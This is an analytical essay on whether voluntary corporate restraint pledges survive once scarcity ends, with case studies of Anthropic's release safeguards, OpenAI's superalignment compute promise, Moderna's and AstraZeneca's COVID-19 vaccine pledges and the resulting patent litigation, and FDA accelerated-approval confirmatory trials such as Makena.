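On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a general release would require highly robust safeguards against misuse for hacking, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On June 9, it called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

Anthropic had moved staff onto the safeguards in the month before launch, and testers in government and private companies had spent the preceding weeks attacking the results. The safeguards therefore existed in some form on June 2, a week before release. Perhaps the last test results had not come in and the company didn't want to announce success early, but "yet to develop" would still be a strange way to describe a system so close to release.

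In the same passage, Anthropic wrote that the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise, which suggests a better explanation. The safeguards it released were strong but far from precise. At launch they blocked almost all questions about biology, including harmless ones, and Anthropic later explained that waiting for much better safeguards would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It may have decided in early June to accept imprecise safeguards for a while, in which case the burden fell on users with innocent questions and not on the victims of cyberattacks. That would be a sensible way to release a dangerous model sooner. This explanation does not fully remove the contradiction, because on June 2 Anthropic had said that it lacked robust safeguards, and had mentioned precision only as an added difficulty.

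Money is another possible explanation. Nolan reports that Anthropic had confidentially filed papers to sell shares to the public just over a week before the release. A successful product would help that sale, although a disastrous one would harm it. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Nolan that the timing was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails". Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reported that Anthropic went from finding no existing safeguards sufficient to releasing a public version in less than three months.

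Events after the release support the June 9 claim more than the June 2 one. When Anthropic tested the flaws in the Amazon report, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too, so the government's order is weaker evidence that the safeguards failed than it first seemed. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both findings come from Anthropic. If they are accurate, the safeguards were roughly as good as the company claimed at launch, and its statement a week earlier was misleading or out of date.

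### How the restriction ended and what it cost

Of the five outcomes, "expired on its own terms" fits best. In April Anthropic said what would let it release a Mythos-class model, and in June it said it had met that condition. Anthropic also kept its narrower statement about Mythos Preview, which it never released to the public. But "make progress" is a very low bar, and Anthropic alone decided when it had cleared it. Someone who thinks the safeguards were not ready on June 9 would say the company dropped its promise.

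The changes in September look more like narrowing. In April, Anthropic had worried about the model's ability both to find flaws and to exploit them, but in September it let the public use Fable 5.1 to find them. The risk may have fallen by then, since Anthropic had predicted in June that many other developers would have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic also presented the new safeguards as a response to customers' complaints, so the cost of keeping the old ones may have mattered too.

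Even if Anthropic cared only about safety in April, the shortage reduced the revenue it lost by being cautious. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on a chip earns $10 when customers use it for Opus and $12 when they use it for Mythos. While people want more Opus than Anthropic can supply, withholding Mythos loses only $2 an hour, because the chip would be busy anyway. If the chip would otherwise sit idle, withholding Mythos loses the full $12. The true gap between the two products may have been much larger, since Mythos Preview's list price was so high. But a company that already sells everything it can produce loses less by withholding a product than the product's price suggests, so the April decision is weak evidence of what Anthropic would do with chips to spare.

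The restraint that remained after June probably cost Anthropic little money as well. Anthropic kept its most dangerous capabilities from the public, but more than 95% of sessions ran without interruption. Security professionals and biologists were the customers who lost the most, and Anthropic was building separate programmes for them.

A few internal records could settle much of the argument. Capacity figures for April and May would show whether Anthropic could have served the public. Dated test results would show how the safeguards performed on June 2 and whether they had improved by June 9. The most useful record would be a pass mark written down before the tests ended. If the safeguards reached such a mark that week, the safety explanation would be hard to doubt. A launch date fixed before the results came in would count against it. Without such records, the clearest test would be whether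 Anthropic holds back a model that it has ample chips to serve but cannot yet make safe.

### When scarcity makes a promise more expensive

When chips are scarce, a company loses less by withholding a product but gives up more by devoting computing power to safety research. In mid-2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would study how to control AI systems far more capable than people. The chips that team used were unavailable for training or running OpenAI's products.

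*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team never received the computing power OpenAI had promised. Quartz's summary of that report adds that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. According to OODA Loop, a member of the team said the company often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised amount. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Two years later, Tech Brew cited a New Yorker finding that the team had received only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

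These accounts come mostly from unnamed people, some of whom may have spoken to more than one reporter and had grievances. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. By disbanding the team that was to receive the chips, OpenAI greatly weakened any argument that it still had three years to keep its four-year promise.

OpenAI's 2026 memo to investors put the company's capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 0.6 in 2024. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 40 megawatts, and 1% to 2% is 2 to 4 megawatts. If OpenAI had meant a fifth of its capacity when it made the promise, those 40 megawatts would have been only about 7% of its capacity a year later. Growth should then have made the promise easier to keep, unless the company's other uses for chips grew just as fast.

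If the reports are right, OpenAI dropped this promise. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later told the New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", which is too vague to count as a replacement. Unlike the battery firm's cap, the promise required a sacrifice from the start, because OpenAI had to hand over chips. By most accounts, the company began refusing requests for them within a year.

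## Vaccine makers' pandemic pledges after supply caught up

In 2020, Moderna and AstraZeneca each promised to forgo money from COVID-19 vaccines while the pandemic lasted. Moderna would not enforce its patents against other vaccine makers, and AstraZeneca would sell its vaccine without making a profit. These promises concern patents and prices, not safety, but they make a good test because the vaccine shortage ended in some of the richest countries well before the pandemic did. When the companies made the promises, no manufacturer could supply the world. Within about a year, those countries had doses to spare, so we can see whether the companies' restraint depended on the shortage or on the pandemic.

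### Moderna's promise and its revision

Moderna's vaccine uses messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein, to train the immune system. On October 8, 2020, Moderna (2020) said that other vaccines in development might be using its patented technology. It said it felt a "special obligation" to help end the pandemic, so it would not enforce its COVID-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the disease "while the pandemic continues". It also offered to license the patents for use after the pandemic.

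The promise cost Moderna almost nothing that day. Regulators in Europe and the United States had not yet authorised any COVID-19 vaccine, so Moderna's main rivals had no sales there for it to claim a share of. The announcement may even have helped its share price. Stephen Hoge, Moderna's president, said in Bloomberg Law's *Moderna Won't Enforce Covid Vaccine Patents During Pandemic* (2020) that investors had begun to notice that the company's patents might apply to other coronavirus vaccines. The medical charity Doctors Without Borders objected the same day, in *Moderna's decision not to enforce COVID-19 vaccine patents during pandemic isn't enough* (2020), that companies should give up all their intellectual property rights over COVID-19 products, not just patents. A new manufacturer would also need know-how, which Moderna had not offered to share.

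By July 2021, the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands were at risk of having to throw away tens of thousands of expiring doses. By February 2022, 91% of people in the UK had had at least one dose. On March 7, 2022, Moderna revised its promise, saying it would "never" enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies making vaccines solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries (Moderna, 2022). It said that everywhere else "vaccine supply is no longer a barrier to access", and that it expected companies using its technology there to respect its patents or take a licence on commercial terms.

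Moderna had promised restraint for as long as the pandemic continued. It justified the change by pointing out that the shortage had ended, and did not claim that the pandemic was over. Its chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told the Wall Street Journal that, with plenty of vaccine available, he didn't see why "we should not get rewarded for the things we invented".

In August 2022, Moderna sued Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech in the United States and Germany, and later in the UK, the Netherlands, Belgium and Ireland. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine, Comirnaty, had reportedly brought in more than $75 billion between the start of 2021 and mid-2024 (Wolters Kluwer, *This may hurt a bit…*, 2024). A 1% royalty on $75 billion would be $750 million. Moderna could hope for only part of that, because in Europe it claimed damages only for sales after it revised its pledge in March 2022.

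The suits did not threaten anyone's supply of vaccine. In Germany, Moderna asked for money, not an order to stop sales, and Klos (2022) suggested in *Moderna sues Pfizer and BioNTech with Freshfields in Europe* that this was probably to protect the supply. Moderna's promise had protected rival manufacturers from having to pay as well as from having to stop, and Moderna now wanted them to pay. It could still argue that the promise had already served its purpose, since the supply was not at risk.

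### Three possible end dates

Two High Court judges in London gave judgment on July 2, 2024. Mr Justice Meade ruled that one of Moderna's two patents was invalid but that Comirnaty infringed the other, which covers a chemical change that stabilises mRNA. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards then decided whether the 2020 promise gave Pfizer and BioNTech a defence, and for how long.

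Moderna first argued that the promise had never covered Pfizer and BioNTech, because they were already developing a vaccine and insisted that they were using their own technology. Richards disagreed, because Moderna had promised not to act against anyone making vaccines to combat the pandemic. In the same statement, Moderna had mentioned rival vaccines already in development and had not excluded them from the promise.

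The parties then disagreed about when the promise ended.

| End date | What happened | Who argued for it |
|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | The UK had more vaccine than it could use | Moderna |
| March 7, 2022 | Moderna published its revision | Moderna, as a fallback |
| May 5, 2023 | The World Health Organization's emergency committee advised that COVID-19 was no longer an international emergency | Pfizer and BioNTech |

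Moderna argued for July 2021 on the grounds that the pandemic ended in each country once supply stopped limiting access to vaccines there. On this view, the promise would have expired in the UK just as keeping it became expensive. Richards rejected this argument for two reasons. He thought a country-by-country end was a contradiction in terms, because a pandemic affects the whole world. He also reasoned that a reader of the promise would not have assumed that plentiful supply meant the end of the pandemic, because when Moderna made it, nobody knew how well the vaccines would work or whether enough people would take them.

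Richards was not fully satisfied with May 2023 as the end of the pandemic either. Moderna had not mentioned the World Health Organization's emergency, or any other test for when the pandemic was over. A manufacturer selling vaccine every day would need to know exactly when its sales began to infringe, and it could not work this out from the promise. If he had to choose between the two, Richards preferred May 2023, because it at least applied to the whole world.

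The judge didn't have to choose, because he held that Moderna had been free to change its mind even while the pandemic continued. It did so on March 7, 2022, when it withdrew the promise from richer countries and kept it for poorer ones. This is an example of narrowing, one of the five outcomes set out for the battery firm. Under Moderna's argument for July 2021, the promise would instead have expired on its own terms.

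Moderna sought no damages for the eight months between July 2021 and March 2022, even though it argued that its promise had already lapsed in the UK by then. Caution may explain this decision as well as principle does, since a claim for those months would have depended on an interpretation of the promise that the judge later rejected. Moderna still reserved the right to argue that its damages for the later period should reflect the head start its rivals had gained.

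### What the disclaimer did

A disclaimer in small print left Moderna free to change its position. American companies routinely add a warning about "forward-looking statements" to their press releases. A 1995 law protects them from shareholder lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, provided they label them as predictions and warn readers what could change. Moderna's warning covered its "stance with respect to enforcement and licensing" of its patents. The company described such statements as "neither promises nor guarantees" and told readers not to rely on them unduly.

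Richards accepted that a reasonable reader would see this as largely standard wording, but he did not think they would ignore it. He took the wording to mean that Moderna could change its mind later and was not making a promise even until then.

Pfizer and BioNTech objected that this defeated Moderna's stated purpose of removing barriers to making vaccines, because no manufacturer would feel safe investing large sums if Moderna could sue whenever it liked. Richards replied that the statement was still useful, because manufacturers could tell from it that Moderna would probably agree to a binding contract if they asked for one.

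Richards did find that Moderna's statement had some legal force. In UK law, a company does not infringe a patent if it has the owner's consent, and he held that a public statement could give consent without a contract. Pfizer and BioNTech therefore had permission for the 17 months from October 2020 to March 2022. But consent can be withdrawn, so they needed to show that Moderna had bound itself in order to be covered until May 2023.

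The first of Pfizer and BioNTech's two arguments was that Moderna had made a contract under Massachusetts law by offering something to anyone who performed a certain act, like a person who offers a reward for a lost watch. Richards found that the disclaimer ruled out any offer, and that Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted one. Someone who returns a watch may want the reward or may simply be honest, so whether they have accepted the offer depends on the circumstances. Pfizer and BioNTech had agreed to supply the UK with 30 million doses in July 2020, three months before Moderna's statement, and they were going to make the vaccine anyway.

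The second argument was that Moderna had waived its rights under US federal law. Richards concluded that a waiver ends a right permanently, whereas a patent owner who temporarily refrains from enforcing its rights regains them all afterwards. He therefore described Moderna's statement as "at most a temporary forbearance to sue". Even if it had been a waiver, Moderna could have retracted it before Pfizer and BioNTech materially changed their position in reliance on it.

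Pfizer and BioNTech might have had a stronger case if they had shown that they relied on Moderna's statement. Wolters Kluwer notes that US courts have sometimes given legal effect to a temporary promise not to sue, but under doctrines that require reliance. It adds that Pfizer and BioNTech had abandoned those arguments before the trial. They accepted in court that they were not claiming to have acted on the statement. Such a claim would have been awkward because they also insisted that they had used their own technology.

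### The criticism from Contreras

Contreras (2024), a law professor who studies patent pledges, criticized the ruling in *Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate*. He welcomed the finding that Moderna's promise had legal force, but thought the judge had given far too much weight to standard wording that almost certainly played no part in Moderna's thinking when it made the promise. He thought the promise should have lasted until May 2023, 14 months longer than the court allowed. He also warned that companies in telecommunications, computing, transport and agriculture depend on similar pledges, and would be worse off if the companies that made them could withdraw them at will.

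His argument about the wording is weaker than his argument about the purpose. Somebody had adapted the disclaimer to mention patents, so it was not pure boilerplate. But it is hard to believe that a company trying to reassure manufacturers meant only to invite them to negotiate. If it did, it could have said so in the main text, where they would have noticed.

Contreras also thought that reliance should have been easy to prove. He argued that even if Pfizer would have made the vaccine anyway, it would have charged a different price had it known it would owe Moderna a royalty. This is plausible for contracts signed in 2021 but less convincing for the UK agreements of 2020, because the companies made one of them three months before Moderna's statement and Pfizer signed others only four days after it. In any case, the companies didn't claim reliance, so a judge could hardly find it.

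Practising lawyers were less troubled by the result. In Pinsent Masons' *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges*, the firm's Ian Turner said it was always going to be difficult to stop a patent owner withdrawing informal consent. He thought Pfizer and BioNTech should have seen that they might need a licence as soon as Moderna revised its promise, if not earlier.

### Later rulings

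A German court has since chosen the same end date. In March 2025, the regional court in Düsseldorf held that Moderna had revoked its permission with the March 2022 press release, and rejected the argument that the permission lasted until May 2023, according to the Landgericht Düsseldorf's *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025). The court ordered Pfizer and BioNTech to disclose their prices and profits and to pay damages, and both companies appealed.

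The later UK appeals concerned the patent, not the promise. The Court of Appeal upheld the patent in August 2025, and the UK Supreme Court (2025) refused to hear a further appeal that December. Klos (2025) reported in *Moderna and Freshfields win against BioNTech and Pfizer* that the case about the promise had already concluded.

Moderna may still collect less than these victories suggest, because not all of its patents have held up. A Dutch court ruled in 2023 that the patent on which Moderna won in London was invalid in the Netherlands. *Moderna loses key mRNA patent in European vaccine fight* (Hockley, 2026) reported that a European Patent Office appeals board had revoked one of the patents Moderna used against Comirnaty. The board was due to hear a challenge in September 2026 to the patent behind the London and Düsseldorf victories. This uncertainty also affects what the original promise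 was worth, because a promise not to enforce a patent costs its owner nothing if the patent turns out to be invalid, and in 2020 Moderna could not be sure that its patents would survive a challenge.

### AstraZeneca's no-profit price

AstraZeneca, which developed its vaccine with the University of Oxford, promised to sell it at no profit for the duration of the pandemic, and permanently in low- and middle-income countries. Unlike Moderna's promise, which cost almost nothing at first, AstraZeneca's was probably expensive from the first dose, because governments were competing for scarce vaccines and would have paid more, as they did to Pfizer and Moderna. The shortage probably also made the promise more damaging to break, because the public would have been furious with a company that did so while people were dying for lack of a vaccine.

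AstraZeneca also had a good deal of control over when the pandemic would count as over. In October 2020, the Financial Times reported on the company's agreement with Fiocruz, a Brazilian public health institute that was going to produce the vaccine. The agreement set the end of the pandemic at July 1, 2021, unless AstraZeneca, acting in good faith, considered it ongoing.

AstraZeneca kept selling at cost through the summer of 2021 instead of taking that early exit. On November 12 it announced it would gradually move to a modest profit as new orders came in. Its chief executive, Pascal Soriot, said the disease was becoming endemic, meaning it would continue to circulate but no longer as an emergency. Two weeks later, the World Health Organization named Omicron a variant of concern, and the international emergency lasted almost another 18 months.

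AstraZeneca still filled its existing pandemic contracts at cost. It changed the price only for new customers, who had nothing but the company's public promise to rely on. Pfizer and BioNTech were in the same position with Moderna, since they had never asked for the binding contract that Richards thought they could have had. (A later section deals with the terms such contracts need.)

### The part that stayed cheap

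Both companies kept their restraint in poorer countries but ended it in richer ones after supply had caught up and before the World Health Organization ended the emergency. Moderna had promised restraint in poorer countries only for the pandemic, but it made that promise permanent the same day it withdrew the one for richer countries.

Keeping the promise in poorer countries probably cost the companies little. Moderna was supplying many of them at its lowest price, so it could not have expected large royalties from rivals selling there. If AstraZeneca had raised its price, it would have sold fewer doses to governments that could barely afford them. Suing or overcharging the poorest buyers would also have damaged either company's reputation the most. Richer countries could pay, and by 2022 their governments had less reason to fear that a patent dispute would leave them without vaccine.

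A company that cared only about getting people vaccinated might also have kept its promises only in poorer countries, since they had the greatest need. We therefore can't tell from these cases whether cost or conscience decided where companies kept their promises. The timing is more informative, at least for Moderna, which had tied its restraint to the pandemic but ended it on the grounds that supply was adequate.

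Even Moderna's permanent promise may be less secure than it sounds. In March 2022, Moderna listed its commitment to the 92 countries among its forward-looking statements, which it again described as "neither promises nor guarantees". By Richards's reasoning, Moderna could withdraw that commitment too. A manufacturer that had built a factory because of the commitment could at least argue that it had relied on it, an argument that Pfizer and BioNTech gave up.

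## Drug trials promised in exchange for early approval

In the United States, a company normally has to show that a new drug helps patients before selling it. Since 1992, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has let companies sell some drugs for serious diseases earlier if they promise to finish proving afterwards that the drugs work. Unlike the vaccine pledges, this promise protects patients' safety, because people take the drug before the proof is complete. It is also less voluntary, since a company can't get early approval without making it.

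A company can't sell a drug until the FDA approves it. Before approval it has no sales to lose, so it can easily promise to run another trial. Once the drug is on sale, that trial could cost the company a great deal, because a bad result might end those sales.

### How the exchange works

Accelerated approval starts with a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the benefit patients care about. For a cancer drug, it might be whether tumours shrink, which researchers can find out sooner than whether patients live longer. The FDA can accept an unproven surrogate as long as the agency considers it reasonably likely to predict that patients will live longer, feel better or function better.

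Before approval, the company commits to dates for submitting the design of a confirmatory trial, completing the trial and reporting the results, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *The Accelerated Approval Program*. It then sells the drug while it runs the trial. If the trial shows a benefit, the FDA grants full approval. If the trial fails, or the company doesn't pursue it diligently, the FDA may withdraw the drug.

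The FDA loses much of its leverage once it approves a drug. Before approval, it can keep the drug off the market by doing nothing. To withdraw it afterwards, the FDA has to notify the company, offer a hearing and defend its case, while the company goes on selling. In 2016 the FDA approved Exondys 51, Sarepta's drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease. Ten years later, Sarepta had missed its deadline for confirmatory data and was still selling the drug, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026).

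Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year, and full approval would add $20 million a year because more insurers would pay for it. Let p be the probability that the confirmatory trial will fail and end the sales. Delaying the trial by a year gains the company an average of p × $100 million in sales it would otherwise have lost, and costs it an average of (1 − p) × $20 million because a drug that works gets full approval a year later. With these invented figures, the company profits from delay whenever the chance of failure is above one in six. The calculation leaves out penalties and the cost of the trial itself, but a company with a weak drug will generally have more to gain from a slow trial than a company with a strong one.

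### Delay without stalling

A trial can also slow down after approval even if the company wants to finish it. Enrolment typically falls once a treatment is on sale, because patients who join the trial may get a placebo, while those who ask a doctor for the drug will get it. Drug makers told Kaltenboeck and colleagues that starting trials before approval helps them recruit. The problem is worst for rare diseases, which have few patients, according to Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*. BioPharma Dive lists changes in standard treatment and in a drug's ownership among the biggest causes of delay.

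The company's motive to delay the trial and its difficulty in recruiting patients both begin at approval, so their effects are hard to separate. Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, looked at 102 uses of cancer drugs that had gone from accelerated to full approval. The median time to full approval was 2.15 years where the confirmatory trial showed that patients lived longer, and 3.70 years for the rest.

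This pattern would appear if companies delayed trials of their weakest drugs, but also if they did their best to finish every trial on time, because detecting a small benefit takes more patients and more time than detecting a large one. Under either explanation, patients should be wary of a drug whose trial is late, as Tibau and colleagues conclude.

### How many trials are late, and how many fail

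After a controversial approval of an Alzheimer's drug in 2021, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined every accelerated approval by the FDA's drug center from 1992 to the end of 2021. The inspector general's 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, counted 278 approvals, of which 104 still had incomplete confirmatory trials. Of these, 35 had at least one trial past its original completion date, and four had trials between five and almost twelve years late. From 2018 to 2021, the public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on the 18 drugs covered by those 35 approvals, before anyone had confirmed whether the drugs worked.

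The inspector general's figure of 34% late understates how often companies miss their deadlines, because it includes trials that were not yet due and leaves out trials that finished late. HCPLive reports on a study that avoided both problems by looking at 100 confirmatory trials that companies had completed, or should have completed, by September 2021. Of those 100 trials, 54 were late.

Most drugs approved early eventually get full approval. The figures below for cancer drugs from 2013 to 2017 come from a study by Liu and colleagues, summarised in the American Association for Cancer Research's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024). Ronnebaum's *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals (AAs)* has the most recent count, which excludes vaccines, blood products, and gene and cell therapies.

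| Source | Approvals covered | Full approval | Withdrawn | Trial unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AACR | 46 for cancer, 2013–2017 | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 for cancer, 1992–2022 | 61% | 18% | 20% |
| Friends of Cancer Research | 344 for all diseases, 1992–2024 | 55% | 13% | 32% |
| Ronnebaum | All diseases, 1992–2025 | 60% | 14% | 26% |

Some of the unfinished trials are not overdue. Friends of Cancer Research counted 110, of which 87 were for drugs approved in the previous five years. The 15% in the study by Liu and colleagues is more troubling, because those drugs had been on sale for a median of 6.3 years.

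A company can win full approval without showing what it promised to show. In 2018 an FDA paper argued that accelerated approval worked well because 55% of the cancer drugs had later shown a benefit. Bishal Gyawali, a cancer doctor, answered in the interview *Only 1 in 5 Cancer Drugs Receiving FDA Accelerated Approval* that surrogate measures do not reflect whether patients live longer or feel better. He and his colleagues had reviewed 93 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2017. Maestro Database's *Assessment of the clinical benefit of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2019) records that confirmatory trials showed longer survival for 19 of them. For another 19, the trials showed improvement only in the surrogate that had won the drug early approval, and for 20 they showed improvement in a different surrogate.

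Liu and colleagues later found a clinical benefit for 43% of the 46 drugs they studied. Another 41% had improved neither survival nor quality of life after more than five years, and the rest had no results yet. 29 of 48 conversions to full approval relied on surrogate endpoints, according to Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024).

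The FDA can have good reasons to accept a surrogate. In many cancer trials, patients who start on the older treatment switch to the new drug when their disease gets worse, which can hide a real difference in survival. But if the FDA accepts a surrogate as confirmation, it is accepting easier proof than was promised, and a count of kept promises will be too high.

### Makena

Makena is a weekly hormone injection that was supposed to prevent premature birth in women who had already had one. In the trial that led to its approval, 36.3% of women on the hormone gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 54.9% on a placebo, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women*. The trial had not shown that the babies were healthier, so when the FDA approved Makena in February 2011, it required a second trial to test this (Witten, 2023, *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing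 Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations*).

The second trial had already begun in November 2009, but the last patient visit was not until October 2018, according to Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal*. The trial included more than 1,700 women, mostly in Russia and Ukraine. In March 2019 Makena's owner, AMAG Pharmaceuticals, announced that the drug had failed. Among women who took it, 11% gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on a placebo. Rates of serious illness and death among newborns were also similar, at 5.4% and 5.2%. BioCentury's *AMAG sinks after Makena misses confirmatory trial* (2019) reported that AMAG's shares fell 18% that day.

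AMAG bought Makena in 2014 for $675 million. Sales rose from $251.6 million in 2015 to $334.1 million in 2016 and $387.2 million in 2017, before generic versions arrived. From the start, a dose cost about $1,500, while pharmacies had been mixing the same hormone for $10 to $20, according to KFF Health News.

Brennan gives original completion dates of 2016 and 2018 for the two studies that the FDA required, and both were later postponed by two years. The failed trial ended in 2018, so it was probably the one due in 2016. If it had ended on time and the FDA had withdrawn Makena at once, AMAG would have lost its 2017 sales, worth more than half of what it had paid for the drug. Those sales are an upper limit on what AMAG gained from the delay that year, because sales are not profit and the FDA would not have acted at once. There is no good evidence that AMAG stalled. The trial was under way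 before AMAG bought the drug, and it relied heavily on patients abroad, perhaps because American women could simply get a prescription and so were hard to recruit.

Makena stayed on the market for another four years after the failure. In October 2019 a panel of FDA advisers voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal, though AMAG pointed out that five of the six practising obstetricians had voted to keep the drug. A year later the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal, and within nine days AMAG requested a hearing. Covis Pharma then bought AMAG. The FDA took until August 2021 to grant the hearing and until October 2022 to hold it.

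At the hearing, Covis accepted that the second trial hadn't confirmed a benefit. It argued that the women in that trial had been at lower risk than those in the first, and offered to limit Makena to high-risk women while it ran a third trial. Its evidence included a new analysis of 87 women from the failed trial. FDA staff objected that Covis had devised its new analyses after seeing the results. When the staff applied one of these analyses to the first trial, they did not find the same pattern.

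Covis also argued that a new trial would be easier to run if Makena stayed on sale, and cited surveys of patients and doctors. The patient representative on the panel disagreed. If someone offered her a place in a trial while the drug was on the market, she said, "I would find a way to get it." But another member feared that patients would be reluctant to join a trial of a drug that the FDA had withdrawn. The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new trial, with one member saying that nobody needs a drug that doesn't work.

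Fortune (2023) reported that Covis had repeatedly tried to keep Makena on the market and had given in to FDA pressure only in the last few months. In April 2023 the FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generics, twelve years after approving the drug and four years after AMAG announced that the trial had failed.

Makena's owners did run the trial, though it finished late. AMAG and Covis had much more to gain by contesting the drug's withdrawal, because the promise to run a trial did not include a promise to stop selling the drug if the trial failed. The FDA also caused part of the delay, taking 19 months to propose withdrawal and another two years to hold the hearing.

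### Securing the trial before approval

More than a year after approval, some companies had not enrolled a single patient in their confirmatory trial, or even finished designing it, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Draft Guidance From FDA*. In December 2022, while the Makena case was still open, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA), which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug. The act also requires companies to report their progress every 180 days instead of once a year, and gives the FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing approval.

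The rule on starting trials applies a general principle about promises, which is to get as much as possible of what was promised before giving up leverage. The FDA can't require the whole trial in advance, because approval would then no longer be early. But it can require the company to enroll patients first, which is the part of the trial that approval makes hardest. A company that has enrolled patients has also already paid for part of the trial, so it would save less by dropping it.

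The FDA can decide when to use this power, because under the law it "may require, as appropriate," that a trial be under way (Pink Sheet, *A Greater Power*). In January 2025 the agency proposed that a trial counts as under way if it has a realistic completion date, is making progress towards that date and has begun enrolling patients (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Accelerated approval*).

Premier Research's *Accelerated Approval and Confirmatory Trials* describes a drug, due for a decision in 2024, that the FDA refused to approve because its maker was still testing doses and had not begun enrolling patients in the confirmatory part of its trial. Patients with the disease already had other drugs, which made the refusal easier to justify. Richard Pazdur, then the FDA's cancer chief, said such refusals should surprise no one, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory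 Trials … Sometimes*.

The evidence that the new procedure speeds up withdrawal comes from a single contested case. The FDA withdrew Pepaxto, a blood cancer drug, seven months after proposing to do so. Under the old procedure, withdrawing Makena took 30 months, but withdrawing Avastin for breast cancer took only 11, so the new procedure may save less time than the comparison with Makena suggests. Pazdur still described Pepaxto's withdrawal as "arduous".

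### Whether trials now start and finish sooner

Confirmatory trials probably start earlier now. Of the 11 new drugs that received accelerated approval in 2023, 10 had a confirmatory trial under way or completed, according to Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect*. The exception was a vaccine for a tropical disease. But the improvement may be modest, because Tibau and colleagues found that 81 of their 102 cancer approvals, nearly all from before the reform, already had a trial under way. This is a rough comparison of new drugs of all kinds with cancer drugs that later won full approval.

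Starting a trial before approval does seem to bring results sooner. In the same study, full approval took a median of 2.78 years if the trial was under way at approval and 5.59 years if it wasn't. Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway* gives averages of 3 and 4.9 years from the FDA's own cancer data. Some of this gap is just the head start, since a five-year trial that began two years before approval will finish three years after it. Patients benefit from that head start even if the trial runs no faster, but it doesn't guarantee a quick result. Makena's trial began 15 months before approval and still took nearly nine years.

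It is much less clear that companies now finish sooner because of the reform. Ronnebaum found that the median time to full approval fell from 45.9 months in 1992–2014 to 33.6 months in 2015–2025. These periods probably refer to the date of early approval, and if so, the later figure is too low. A drug that reached the market in 2022 is counted only if its trial finished within about three years, so the data don't yet include slower trials from that year. Reported declines in the time to withdrawal have the same weakness.

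The FDA had also become stricter before Congress acted. According to Kaltenboeck and colleagues, it withdrew six approvals for cancer uses between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, and the increase began before the reform. Most companies withdrew their drugs voluntarily when the FDA asked.

Dardouri and DiStefano found in *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty* that 24 confirmatory requirements were unfinished and past their original due dates in January 2026. Half were less than about five months late, seven were more than a year late, and the longest delay was 59 months. This looks better than the inspector general's findings in 2022, when the longest delay was nearly twelve years, though the two counts used different methods.

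The drugs that can best test the reform have only begun to reach their trial deadlines. For drugs given accelerated approval between 2021 and 2025, companies expect to finish the trials a median of 47.4 months after approval, according to Ronnebaum. On that schedule, the trial for a drug approved in January 2023 would be due around the end of 2026.

### The cost of making patients wait

If the FDA holds back a good drug until its maker has enrolled patients in a trial, some people will get it too late. Merck says accelerated approval brought its cancer drug Keytruda to patients about three years sooner. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life among 911,000 patients by 2022, or about three and a half months per patient. Waiting a few months for a trial to start would lose only part of that gain, but the wait could matter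 a great deal to someone with a fatal disease.

Small companies have a harder time meeting the requirement, because they may need the approval to pay for the trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes Forzinity, a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disease with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. Approval would give Stealth a voucher for faster FDA review of another drug, which the company planned to sell to fund its confirmatory trial. A strict rule would have required the trial before approval, when Stealth did not yet have the voucher to sell.

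The FDA approved Forzinity in September 2025 anyway, and Stealth had to begin enrolling patients in early 2026. Stealth had first applied in 2021. Much of the wait came from a dispute over weak evidence, so the new rule wasn't the main reason for the delay.

Exceptions like this may be sensible for very rare diseases, but they leave the FDA relying, as it did before the reform, on a company to start its trial after it has received early approval. According to Citeline's *Accelerated Approval*, experts at a National Academies meeting proposed a compromise in which the FDA would normally expect a trial to be under way and would publicly explain any exception.

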